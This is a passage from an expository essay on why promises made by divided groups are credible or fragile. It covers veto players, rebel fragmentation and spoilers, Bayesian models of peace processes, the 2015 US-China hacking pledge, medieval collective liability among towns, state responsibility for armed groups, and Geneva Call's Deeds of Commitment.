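| Any 3 | 0.058 |
| Any 4 | 0.0067 |
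| All 5 | 0.00032 |

If each of five members independently has a 0.2 chance of wanting to break a promise, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. With the same members and the same wishes, the promise is therefore about 2,000 times more likely to break when any one member can break it than when all must agree. Adding members widens the gap. With ten, the chance that all want to break the promise falls to about one in ten million, while the chance that at least one does rises to 0.89.

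Dividing power makes a group's promises stronger if several members must agree before the group can break them, but weaker if any member can break them alone. This difference largely explains why people disagree about dividing power, since observers may describe both arrangements that way. After 1688, the English Crown and Parliament both had to agree before the state could change the terms of a loan, so bringing in Parliament made default harder. By contrast, when five militias sign a ceasefire, any one of them can end it by attacking the army. The same government can be in both positions if it needs a parliamentary majority to overrule its central bank but only a minister's signature to devalue.

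These figures assume that the members' wishes are independent, which they seldom are. A simple way to add correlation is to suppose that, with probability r, the members all face the same pressures and so want the same thing, and that otherwise each decides separately. Each member still wants to break the promise with probability 0.2 overall, and r is the correlation between any two members' wishes.

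| Correlation | All 5 must agree | Any 1 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between members' decisions makes a unanimous decision to break the promise about 60 times more likely than if members decided independently. Vetoes therefore protect the promise much less than the number of veto holders suggests if one event, such as a war or a financial crisis, could change everyone's mind at once. When any one member can break the promise, correlation makes a breach less likely, but only a strong correlation helps much.

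Opposed interests have the reverse effect, strengthening a promise that can be broken only by unanimous agreement and weakening one that any member can break alone. If exactly one of the five wants to break the promise at any given time, it is completely safe under the first rule and certain to be broken under the second. This fits Keefer and Stasavage's finding that vetoes protect central bank governors best when the veto players' preferences are far apart.

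### When everyone means well

Even an unselfish member may break a promise, because he sincerely thinks that circumstances have changed and that the group would be better off without the promise. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If each acts on his own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for them all, so the group will take harmful actions too often even if nobody's judgment is biased.

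Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a promise would leave the group 1 unit worse off, and that each member's estimate of the effect has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone would wrongly favour breaking the promise about 16% of the time. If any one of five members can break it, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 58%.

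The members would break the promise much less often if they pooled their opinions. If they followed the average of their five estimates, they would break it about 1.3% of the time, and with a majority vote about 3%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that members share information where possible, and otherwise that each member give weight to the fact that others who could have acted chose not to. They called this a principle of conformity. It is sensible advice for a member of a loose group, but an outsider cannot rely on members to follow it, because a member who is confident enough to act alone may also be confident enough to ignore it.

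### Promises to act

Vetoes protect the status quo, whether or not the group promised to keep it. They help a group keep a promise not to do something, such as raise a tariff, because breaking the promise requires a decision that any veto player can block. But if a group promises to pass a law or destroy its weapons, it breaks the promise by doing nothing, and a single veto player can stop it from acting.

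The earlier table therefore applies in reverse to such promises. If five members must all consent before the group can act, and each independently refuses with probability 0.2, the promise fails with probability 0.67. An outsider who wants action should prefer a group in which one person can deliver it. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and President Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise. Putnam noted that the Germans and Japanese had irreversibly carried out their side more than six months before Carter acted. Carter still kept his word, and Putnam thought breaking it would have hurt him too much at home and abroad. It also helped that Carter could lift the price controls himself, without a new vote in Congress.

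Repaying a loan is also a promise to act, but the English vetoes still worked because of how Parliament wrote the loans. From the 1690s it set aside particular taxes by statute to pay the interest on each new long-term loan, so the king no longer chose each year whether to pay. In 1698 it added a separate fund to cover any shortfall. Stopping payment now required a change in the law, so Parliament had in effect turned a promise to act into a promise to refrain, which its veto could protect.

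A group that cannot make the whole series of decisions in advance seems to face a choice between keeping its policies steady and being able to change them when it must. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) uses the theory of repeated games to argue that this choice is avoidable, and that some countries can be both more credible and more adaptable than others. Veto players who expect to deal with one another for years can exchange favours. One may consent to a change today because he will need the others' consent later. A coalition that may soon split has less to offer a reluctant member.

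## What happens when leaders cannot control their own members?

A single battalion that ignores its orders can end a ceasefire its leaders meant to keep, a problem known as involuntary defection. The opposing army takes the same casualties whether the rebel leaders ordered the attack or failed to prevent it, but how it should respond depends a good deal on which happened. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in civil wars, where leaders often have weak control over their followers and a wrong guess about whether an attack was ordered can restart the fighting.

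### How divided is a movement?

People call a rebel movement fragmented for different reasons, and *A Plague of Initials* (Bakke, Cunningham and Seymour, 2012) combines three of them. By its definition, a movement is more fragmented when it has more organisations, not counting any that accept a higher command. It is also more fragmented when several organisations share power instead of one holding most of it, and when its shared institutions are weaker. The institutions are stronger when more of the important organisations belong to them and when they can do more to monitor and constrain those members.

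When fighting broke out in Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988, the Armenian side had as many as fifty paramilitary groups, and the governments in Armenia and Karabakh had different aims. In late 1992 a State Defence Committee took charge and brought the militias into a regular army. Azerbaijan's governments never managed to organise their own militias, and Bakke and colleagues think this difference explains much of the Armenian victory by the 1994 ceasefire.

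In Kosovo, the distribution of power within the movement changed. A pacifist party, the Democratic League, won unofficial elections in a landslide in 1992 and ran a parallel state for Kosovo's Albanians. The Kosovo Liberation Army began its insurgency in 1997, and within a year most of the public's support had shifted to it. The Democratic League was still the movement's dominant organisation in 1996, but a promise of restraint it made then would have meant little two years later.

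So a negotiator learns less than he might hope from counting factions. Ten organisations under a joint command that can punish them may be a safer partner than two equal rivals with no ties to each other. But all these measures describe relations between organisations, so they do not show whether an order reaches the men at a checkpoint. That may matter just as much to a ceasefire, and it is harder to observe from outside.

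### More parties, longer wars

David Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, used monthly data and found that civil wars last longer when they have more veto players, the parties that must approve a settlement. His later book, *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, covers more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War. One of its chapters, *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (2012), reports that a war with four veto players was nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two.

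Each extra party to a war brings its own minimum demands, so fewer settlements satisfy everyone. It also knows its own strength better than the others do, and has a reason to hold out, because the last party to sign can demand large concessions for ending the war. Alliances may shift during the talks and upset earlier agreements. In *Blocking Resolution* (2010), Cunningham argued that a foreign state that intervenes to pursue its own agenda becomes another party that must approve the settlement.

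Some of the correlation probably reflects reverse causation, since a long war gives a movement more time to split. The government may also cause the split. *One for All*, a 2023 study of armed groups between 1946 and 2008, found that rebel groups were more likely to fragment after massive state violence against the civilians who supported them. Duyvesteyn and Schuurman (2011) warn that negotiating can also divide a party and lead its hardliners to commit more and worse violence. A government that attacks a movement's civilian supporters and then negotiates with its leaders may find that those leaders no longer speak for many people.

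Division also affects whether leaders want peace. Kathleen Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. Their factions compete with each other as well as with the state. In *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (2012), she, Bakke and Seymour report that when a new faction appears, the existing ones use violence to stay relevant. If a leader makes a concession in these conditions, his rivals can call him a sellout. He may therefore break a ceasefire to keep his followers, which makes it hard to tell whether he defected by choice.

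### Spoilers

Stephen Stedman gave the standard account of people who wreck peace agreements in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (1997). His spoilers are leaders and parties who think that a negotiated peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it. (The word also suits a member of any group who acts to wreck an agreement that the others want to keep, with or without violence.)

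Stedman separated spoilers by what they want. Some have limited aims, such as security or a share of power, and a better offer may satisfy them. Greedy spoilers expand their demands when the risks look low. Total spoilers want all the power, so concessions will not satisfy them. He also asked whether the problem came from the leader or the followers, because replacing a leader helps only if the followers would accept peace under someone else.

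The Khmer Rouge signed the Cambodian peace agreement of 1991, then refused to disarm and boycotted the election. The United Nations held the election without them in 1993, and most registered voters took part. Stedman compared this approach to a train that leaves the station whether or not everyone is aboard. It could work in Cambodia because the remaining parties could govern without the Khmer Rouge. It is harder for the other side to go ahead without those who reject a deal when they belong to the movement whose leaders agreed to it.

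### How one attack can end a peace process

Kydd and Walter (2002), in *Sabotaging the Peace*, built a game-theoretic model of this situation. A government has reached a deal with moderate rebel leaders, while extremists on the rebel side want the war to continue. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Carrying out the deal will expose the government, for instance because it has to hand over territory. It wants to proceed only if the moderates will keep their side afterwards.
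2. The moderates know whether they intend to, but the government does not.
3. The extremists try to attack, and the moderates decide how hard to stop them.
4. The government sees whether an attack happens, but has a poor view of how hard the moderates tried. It revises its opinion of them.
5. It carries out the deal if it still trusts them enough.

Extremists can succeed without defeating anyone if an attack persuades the government that the moderates cannot or will not control their own side. Kydd and Walter point out in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) that Iranian radicals seized the American embassy in Tehran three days after Iran's fairly moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser and was photographed shaking his hand. Hamas timed attacks to coincide with the ratification and implementation of Israeli-Palestinian accords.

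Some invented numbers show how much damage one attack can do. Suppose the government starts with a 0.7 probability that the rebel leaders are trustworthy, meaning that they intend to keep the deal. It thinks the chance of an attack during the talks is 0.3 if they are trustworthy and 0.8 if they are not. If an attack happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

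(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.21/0.45 ≈ 0.47.

If the government would gain as much from a deal the leaders kept as it would lose from one they broke, it should go ahead only when its trust is above 0.5. One attack is then enough to stop the government from going ahead, even though the leaders may have done all they could. If the period had passed without an attack, trust would have risen to about 0.89.

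The main result of Kydd and Walter's model is that extremists are most likely to derail a peace process when the government thinks the moderates are strong, even though strong moderates might seem the safest partners. The table shows the same calculation for leaders with different degrees of control, each starting from a trust of 0.7.

| What the government believes about the leaders | Chance of attack if trustworthy | Chance of attack if not | Trust after one attack |
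|---|---|---|---|
| They have firm control | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| They may or may not have control | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| They have no control | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |

When leaders plainly could have prevented an attack, the government concludes that they chose not to, but it learns nothing about their intentions from an attack they plainly could not have prevented. Kydd and Walter think this is why terrorism did so much harm to the Oslo peace process after Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian election of 1996. Israelis could now see that he was popular and powerful, so they took continued attacks as a sign that he was unwilling to stop them.

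The table also shows why leaders who cheat like to say they cannot control their members. But a government that believes them should not be much reassured. Suppose the 0.7 in the middle row is made up of a 0.5 chance that the leaders are trustworthy and in control, and a 0.2 chance that they are trustworthy but powerless. The chance of an attack is 0.1 if they are in control and 0.8 if they are powerless, which averages to the 0.3 used above. After an attack, the chance that they are trustworthy is still 0.47, but the chance that they are both trustworthy and in control has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.11.

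So an attack should reduce confidence in the group's promise much more than confidence in its leaders' honesty. A government deciding whether to keep talking might use the 0.47 for the leaders' honesty, but one about to withdraw its troops from a valley should use the 0.11 for the group's promise.

Better information would help, and Kydd and Walter recommend that a third party monitor how the sides carry out the deal. Suppose the chance that the monitor reports serious efforts by the leaders to arrest the attackers is 0.9 if the leaders are trustworthy and 0.2 if they are not. If the monitor makes such a report and the government believes it, the government's trust would recover from 0.47 to about 0.80.

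All this assumes that untrustworthy leaders do less than honest ones to prevent attacks. But a leader who plans to break the deal once he has the territory has a strong reason to crack down now. If he cracks down as hard as an honest leader would, the government cannot learn anything about him from an attack or a quiet month.

Kydd and Walter also report that, of fourteen civil war agreements signed between 1988 and 1998, the parties carried out 25% when terrorist violence accompanied the negotiations and 60% when it did not. Those percentages represent one of four agreements and six of ten, so a couple of different outcomes would have removed the gap. Extremists may also choose to attack peace processes that already look shaky. The figures fit the model, but support for it has to come mostly from its logic and the Israeli-Palestinian case.

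### Peace with only part of a movement

Many mediators have concluded that a peace agreement should include every armed group, since any group left out may keep fighting and draw the others back into war. In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) tested this on 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts, using data from 1989 to 2004. She estimated how long peace lasted after each agreement, in the conflict as a whole and between the government and each rebel group.

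Groups outside an agreement were more likely to fight than groups that had signed, and leaving a group out reduced the chance of peace in the conflict as a whole. But it did not make the signatories more likely to return to war with each other, even when the excluded group was fighting. Nilsson argues that the signatories expected violence from excluded groups and took it into account when deciding whether to sign, so they had no reason to change their minds when it came.

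This is compatible with Kydd and Walter's model, although it looks like evidence against it. In their model, an attack reduces trust because the government thinks the leaders who signed were responsible for preventing it. When an excluded organisation with its own command attacks, the government learns little about the groups that signed. This case resembles the bottom row of the table, where trust stays at 0.70.

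In August 1998, four months after the Good Friday Agreement, the Real IRA killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh, Northern Ireland. The group had broken away from the Provisional IRA the previous year because it rejected the ceasefire. The split had at least made it clear which group was responsible, and the agreement survived.

Joseph Young and Michael Findley's findings are less encouraging. According to a summary from American University (2016), they found that terrorism by fringe groups can derail peace processes in civil wars, and that attacks after a lull often lead to renewed war. Nilsson also found that excluding groups from an agreement was bad for peace overall, so the disagreement is only about whether outsiders' violence spreads to the parties that signed.

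Her answer warrants some caution. Governments choose which groups to sign with, and presumably sign partial deals when they expect them to survive, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a mediator excluded a group that the signatories thought they needed. It also comes from 40 conflicts, some with several agreements (Chad had nine), and a sample of that size could miss a moderate effect. Finally, the dataset includes a rebel group only if its fighting with the government killed at least 25 people in at least one year, and it treats each group as a single actor. It is therefore better suited to showing whether organisations went back to war than whether their members obeyed a ceasefire.

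Partial agreements remain common. In its 2026 yearbook, Escola de Cultura de Pau, a peace research institute in Barcelona, lists separate peace processes for five armed groups or their successors in Colombia. In Chad, it records consultations with a rebel faction that did not sign the Doha Agreement of 2022. Partial agreements appeal to outsiders because each promise covers only the people its maker might control, but they leave other groups still fighting.

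### Buying commanders one at a time

Fragmentation can even help end a war if the government no longer needs the movement's promise. Jesse Driscoll made this argument about Tajikistan in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?* (2012). The civil war there began in 1992. In 1997, the government and the United Tajik Opposition signed a general agreement that gave the opposition 30% of government posts.

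In Driscoll's account, a rebel movement that was splitting apart could be a sign that the settlement was working. Individual field commanders wanted jobs, property and protection for themselves and their men, which the government could offer privately. Because there were many commanders and a limited number of good posts, each had reason to settle before the others did, and a commander who held out had fewer allies left to fight beside. In the usual account, by contrast, rebels fear that the government will turn on them once they disarm, and division makes it harder for them to reach a deal.

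This differs from the holdout problem that Cunningham described because the Tajik government did not need everyone to agree. If peace requires the agreement of all four armies in a war, the last to agree can demand large concessions. If it requires any thirty commanders out of a hundred, they have to compete to be included in the deal. Fragmentation is therefore much less of an obstacle when no single faction is large enough to keep the war going.

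Tajikistan is only one case, and a government elsewhere may have no posts worth offering. Over the following years, President Rahmon also removed many of the commanders he had brought in and jailed some of them. By then they had lost the organisation that might have made him keep his word. Driscoll describes a way to end a war with a group that cannot commit itself, but it does not make the group's commitments more credible.

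### A short truce as a test

Outsiders can sometimes test whether a group's leaders control their members before relying on the group's promise. In June 2018 the Taliban and the Afghan government both observed a three-day ceasefire for the Eid holiday, and Taliban fighters largely stopped shooting when their leaders told them to. The United States later asked for a second demonstration, a week of reduced violence, before it would sign an agreement with the Taliban. The week began on 22 February 2020. Violence fell sharply, and the United States and the Taliban signed the agreement in Doha on 29 February.

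The week of reduced violence before the Doha agreement was useful because it tested the Taliban leaders' control over their fighters separately from their intentions. A leader can pass such a test only if he controls his members, whether or not he is honest. After the agreement, the Taliban mostly refrained from attacking American troops but stepped up their attacks on Afghan forces, so the Americans had been right about the movement's discipline. This discipline did not protect the Afghan government, because the Taliban had not promised to leave its forces alone.

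A short truce is also an easy order to obey. Fighters who will rest for a week may still refuse to hand over their weapons or give up the income from a roadblock, and groups often split when leaders ask for something of that kind. A short truce is therefore a better test for identifying leaders who have no control than for measuring how much control the others have. Good studies of command structure and ceasefires are scarcer than studies of the number of rebel groups, probably because researchers can count organisations from public sources but would need access to an armed group to see who obeys whom.

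### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

States with professional armies and police can also have trouble controlling the people who act for them, especially when they use people outside the ordinary chain of command. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage.

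The hackers on the Chinese side did not all answer to the same people. Some were soldiers; in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five officers of a military unit in Shanghai with stealing from American companies. Others worked for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, often through its provincial offices, which hired private firms. The American government later said that some of these contractors also hacked for their own profit, without official approval.

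In June 2016 the security company FireEye published *Redline Drawn*, a study of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests. The company counted 262 network break-ins by these groups since 2013 and reported that break-ins had fallen by about 90% over two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese operations, and American pressure, including the 2014 charges. It also found that 13 groups had broken into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan since the pledge.

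In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies in the United States. They said the men had worked with the Tianjin office of China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general said this violated China's 2015 commitment. China denied the allegations.

It is hard to say how well China complied. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may reflect more careful hackers. Around the same time, hacking work seems to have moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were generally better at avoiding detection. Even when a theft was detected, whether it broke the pledge depended on its purpose. An air force and a manufacturer can both use stolen plans for a jet engine, and an investigator who discovers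 the theft cannot tell which of them asked for it.

The word "knowingly" made this harder still. If a contractor stole designs on his own initiative and sold them to a company, Beijing would not have been in breach unless officials knew and supported him. In March 2025, for example, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking firm, alleging that it carried out some intrusions at the request of security agencies and others on its own initiative, then offered the results to at least 43 of the agencies' offices. Most of the targets they described were dissidents, news organisations and governments, so the case is better evidence of who gave the orders than of commercial theft.

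If we apply Kydd and Walter's argument, Washington might have read the record in two ways. If the fall in intrusions between 2014 and 2016 was real and Beijing had ordered it, Beijing had shown that it could control many of its hackers, and later thefts look like its choice. If the military stopped but the provincial offices and their contractors carried on, the same thefts may show that Xi's promise never reached the people who were by then doing most of the hacking. The two governments had set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for complaints, but neither government let the other inspect anything that would have settled the question.

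## Can outsiders make a loose group police itself?

An outsider who cannot tell which member of a group broke its promise can still hold the whole group answerable. The other members can usually identify the culprit far more cheaply than the outsider can, and a penalty that hurts all of them gives them a reason to do so. In *Of Sinners and Scapegoats*, Dillbary and Miceli (2023) report that defenders of collective sanctions expect two benefits. Members will watch one another beforehand, and afterwards they will reveal who did it. Dillbary and Miceli describe the literature on the subject as small and mostly informal. (One of the better-known legal treatments is Daryl Levinson's *Collective Sanctions*, from 2003.)

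### Who pays for the policing?

Suppose an unidentified member of a group of twenty cheats an outsider, who then suspends trade with all of them. The suspension costs each member 2, or 40 in total. Trade will resume if the members find and punish the cheat, which costs 5. The group would gain 35 by doing this, but a member who did it alone would pay 5 to save himself 2, so nobody volunteers and the suspension continues.

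If the nineteen honest members split the cost, each pays about 0.26 to save 2. Even if only three of them split it, each pays about 1.67, which is still less than 2. Collective liability can therefore work if the group has a treasury, a membership fee, or a few members who trust one another to pay their share, but some loose groups have none of these.

The outsider might try to get round this by raising the penalty above 5 per member, or more than 100 in total, so that one member would gain by acting alone. This works badly because each member would still prefer somebody else to act. Suppose the penalty is 6 each and the honest members cannot agree on who should act. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, each acts just often enough to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting, and the chance that nobody acts is about 82%. With a penalty of 20 each, or 400 in total,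 it is still about 23%. If nobody acts, the outsider may conclude that the penalty was too small, when the problem is that the members have no way to share the burden of acting.

Unequal stakes can help. A merchant who does half the group's trade might lose 20 from the suspension and so be willing to pay the 5 himself. Firms that could all suffer for one firm's accident also have a reason to share the cost of inspections, as American nuclear operators do.

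### Policing or feuding

In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), James Fearon and David Laitin modelled two ethnic groups whose members regularly deal with each other. People in the model know the reputations of individuals in their own group but can't tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by a member of the other group therefore knows only which group the cheat belongs to.

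Fearon and Laitin found two self-enforcing ways to keep the peace between groups. In a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a quarrel between two individuals to spread quickly to both groups, and fear of this deters people from cheating. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's own group to identify and punish him.

The difference matters when people make mistakes. If two groups have twenty members each and each member complies 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of the forty lapses in a given round is about 33%. If every lapse started a permanent feud, the feud would begin on average in the third round. Under in-group policing, the group punishes only the member who lapsed, and everyone else keeps trading.

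But in-group policing is hard for victims, who have to hold back and trust strangers to punish one of their own, even though they may never see the punishment. It also depends on members being willing to punish. In the model, they do this by refusing to cooperate with the culprit, and they lose fairly little by it. Where they would lose more, they may need the threat of a feud to make them punish. Medieval merchants combined in-group policing with the threat of feuds.

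### How medieval towns answered for their merchants

The economic historian Avner Greif describes this arrangement, which he calls the community responsibility system, in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*. In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from distant European towns lent to one another even though no court had authority over both sides and they might never meet again. Greif argues that they could do this because each town answered for its own merchants. Suppose that a merchant from town B borrows money in town L and does not repay it:

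1. The lender complains to L's court. If it finds the complaint valid, it impounds the goods of every merchant from B in its territory and demands compensation.
2. B's court examines the complaint too. If it agrees, it fines the defaulter and pays L's court.
3. L's court compensates the lender and returns the goods.
4. If B refuses to pay, L keeps the goods and the towns stop trading.

The fine has to be large enough to cover the debt and the cost of enforcing it. Say the loan was 100 and the interest 10, and that the lender spent 2 on complaining, L's court 3 on checking and B's court 4. L demands 115, and B adds its own 4 and fines the defaulter 119. He would have paid 110 by keeping his word, so cheating leaves him 9 worse off, and the honest merchants of B get their goods back. This solves the cost-sharing problem in the example of the twenty traders, because B already has a court that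 can collect money, and the court charges the cheat for the policing.

In Greif's model, the towns follow these rules if two conditions hold. First, the living members of B must value future trade and the impounded goods, taken together, at no less than 119, the cost of the dispute. Second, L must gain more from continued lending than from keeping everything it has impounded.

The system also dealt with the problem of a known last round, such as a merchant's final voyage, when he had no future trade to lose. The younger merchants of his town still wanted to borrow, and the town's court served their interests as well as his. Greif concludes that these courts treated foreigners fairly because they were biased in favour of their own members.

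Two honest courts could still disagree. If B paid whenever L demanded it, L would have a reason to invent debts, and if L always dropped its demands, B would never pay. Towns therefore suspended trade for a limited time when they disagreed, which made lying costly for both. In 1238, for example, a woman named Beatrice asked a Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa over a debt, and the court agreed after Pisa refused to pay.

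Greif found such rules in 33 of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300. By 1256, English towns with 65% of the country's urban population had charters that allowed them to impound goods in this way. That is good evidence that the system was widespread, but it doesn't show how much trade depended on it. Two episodes are better evidence of that. In 1326 the French king decided that trade at the Champagne fairs had declined because royal officials had taken over legal authority there, and he restored the old system. In England, a statute of 1275 abolished collective liability for debt, and according to another from 1283, merchants had become poorer because they had no quick way to recover debts.

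Both explanations came from the rulers themselves, and much else was changing at the time. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) disagree with Greif about the fairs, whose success they credit mainly to public authorities such as the counts of Champagne.

### Why the towns gave it up

By the late thirteenth century the system was in decline, and Greif thinks it had undermined itself. It encouraged trade, which made towns larger and more numerous, and members of a large town no longer all knew one another. This made it easier for strangers to pretend to belong to a town and for the town to disown its debtors. At the St Ives fair in 1275, merchants from Leicester answered a claim over Thomas Coventry's debt by saying that he was not a member of their community. Shortly afterwards, Coventry turned up, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had brought the claim.

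Defaulters could also leave town. Between 1254 and 1298, Florence made at least twelve treaties with other Italian cities that let each detain merchants fleeing from the other. In England, merchants could protect a loan by paying to register it with the royal chancery. The number of debts in those records rose from one for 1257 to 43 for 1271, which suggests that lenders had stopped relying on the debtor's town.

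The richest merchants came to oppose the system too. They could borrow on their own reputations, so they gained little from their town's guarantee, and they had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize. After they took control of Florence in the second half of the century, they negotiated a series of treaties to move away from collective liability.

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, put more weight on changes in trade. They argue that better ships and other changes in the costs and risks of long-distance trade altered the kinds of deals merchants made, in ways that favoured state courts. They also find that the existence of courts weakens enforcement by communities. The two accounts are compatible, but Greif's is more useful for judging a loose group today. A coalition of militias with uncertain membership, easy exit and unequal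 stakes has the problems of a late thirteenth-century town from the start, and usually has no court.

### Punishing the innocent

The obvious objection to collective sanctions is that they punish people who did nothing wrong. Medieval students could lose their belongings over the debts of merchants from home, and students in Bologna were asking for immunity as early as 1155. In wartime, the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) forbids collective penalties against civilians in enemy hands. Dillbary and Miceli also argue that many enforcers act out of self-interest or bigotry, and that even those who want to deter wrongdoing discount or ignore the harm to innocent members.

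One defense of punishing the whole group is that members accept the risk along with the benefits of belonging. This is fairly convincing for a merchant who could borrow abroad because lenders trusted his town, but not for a villager who merely shares a rebel's ethnicity. Another is that the group can compensate the innocent. The charters of Leeds and Great Yarmouth required a defaulter to repay any townsman who lost goods because of him, or else lose his property and leave town. A defender might also say that an outsider who cannot punish the group will refuse to deal with any of its members, which could hurt the innocent more.

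All these replies assume that members can find or stop the culprit. In *HUD v. Rucker* (2002), the United States Supreme Court upheld a policy that let public housing authorities evict tenants for drug offences by relatives or guests, even if the tenant knew nothing about the offence. Evicting a tenant who could not have known may frighten other tenants into watching their families more closely, but it punishes her for an offence she could not have prevented.

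A sanction can also unite members behind the offender. If they come to see the outsider as an enemy, anyone who names the culprit looks like a traitor, and the burden of policing rises far above the 5 in the earlier example. Once it exceeds 40, the group does better to put up with the suspension. If the pressure splits the group instead, the outsider is no better off, because a divided group has more trouble policing anyone. The outsider may even damage the body that does the policing. During the second intifada, Israel demanded that the Palestinian Authority stop attacks by militants while bombing the Authority's police stations.

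Outsiders can reduce these risks by announcing the penalty in advance, keeping it small and ending it promptly. Letting the group punish its own member probably also helps, because handing him over to a rival is more humiliating. A Florentine statute of 1325 allowed retaliation in cases such as lost money or goods, damaged property and extortionate taxes, but Florence did not allow it for bodily offences. Towns also resumed trade after a time, even if the other side had not paid in full.

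### When must a sponsor answer for others?

Before holding a group responsible, an outsider has to decide whose acts count as the group's. This is especially hard when a government works through people outside its ranks. International courts have developed two competing tests for this, both in cases about states that backed armed groups abroad.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered abuses by the contras, rebels whom the United States had financed, trained and armed. The United States had also helped to select targets and plan operations. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the abuses, because responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, which included laying mines in Nicaraguan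 ports and supporting the contras.

The appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in *Tadić* (1999) to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of the government in Belgrade. For an organised group with a hierarchy, it required only "overall control", meaning that the state finances or equips the group and also helps to coordinate or plan its military activity. The state need not have ordered a particular act. For lone individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or later public approval.

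If a state pays and arms a militia and helps plan its campaign, and the militia then commits a massacre the state did not order, the state would probably be responsible under the overall control test but not under the effective control test. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for state responsibility. It said the overall control test might still be suitable for deciding whether a war counts as international, which was the question in *Tadić*.

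Under the effective control test, a sponsor is responsible for less if it gives fewer orders, so it has a reason to stay uninvolved. The overall control test gives it more reason to police the group, but may hold it responsible for acts it could not have stopped. Even under that test, a sponsor can reduce its liability by using unorganised individuals. The law is stricter about a state's own soldiers, since a state is responsible for what they do in that capacity even when they disobey orders.

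### What Geneva Call asks of armed groups

Rebel groups cannot join most treaties, and the treaties that bind them provide little monitoring of whether they comply. Bongard and Somer (2011) point out in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* that neither of the two main sets of treaty rules for armed groups in civil wars provides for monitoring. One of them, Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions, applies only to groups that control some territory and have a responsible command.

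Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has tried to fill this gap since 2000 with pledges called Deeds of Commitment. Its *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* lists five, covering landmines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. A group's political and military leaders sign the whole text without changes, Geneva Call countersigns it, and the Canton of Geneva keeps a copy. In law, the deed is a unilateral declaration by the group, and signing it does not change the group's legal status.

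The leaders promise to enforce the deed among their fighters and to let Geneva Call verify compliance. A plan then sets a date for each step, such as issuing orders or training fighters. Safeguarding Health in Conflict's *Engaging Armed Non-State Actors in Protecting Health in Conflict* describes three layers of monitoring: the group's own reports, information from third parties, and field visits. Visits seem infrequent. In a progress report on Agenda for Humanity's *Respect and protect civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of hostilities* page, Geneva Call counted three monitoring visits in a period when eight Syrian groups signed deeds.

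If Geneva Call confirms a violation, it first raises it privately with the group's leaders and urges them to put it right. In the worst cases it could publish the violation, stop talking to the group or repudiate the deed. It says no case has gone that far. Signatories may have behaved well enough to avoid it, but Geneva Call also has a reason to hold back, because such a step would lose it access to the group and most of its influence.

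The evidence that the deeds work comes largely from Geneva Call. Bongard and Somer conclude from experience with the landmine deed that such arrangements can improve compliance with at least some humanitarian rules, but both worked for the organisation. Some results of the landmine deed are easy to count. Geneva Call reports, for instance, that the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, had destroyed 20,493 stockpiled mines. But the Polisario had been observing a ceasefire since 1991, so giving up mines was probably easier for it than for a group in the middle of a war. Compliance with a ban on sexual violence is much harder to measure, because victims often have good reason to stay silent.

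Even strong results would be of limited use for judging loose groups, because Geneva Call lets a group sign only if its orders reach every level of command and staff can travel freely in the territory it controls. Geneva Call keeps talking to groups that fail either condition.

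## When have rival firms and states kept joint promises?

Unlike an armed group that gives up landmines, which makes its promise to outsiders, rival firms that agree to keep prices high make their promise to one another. Each firm would earn more by secretly breaking the agreement while the others comply. Most countries now forbid such groups, which economists call cartels, so the members cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement. If cartels can keep their promises, something other than an outside enforcer must lead the members to comply.

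### Catching a secret price cut

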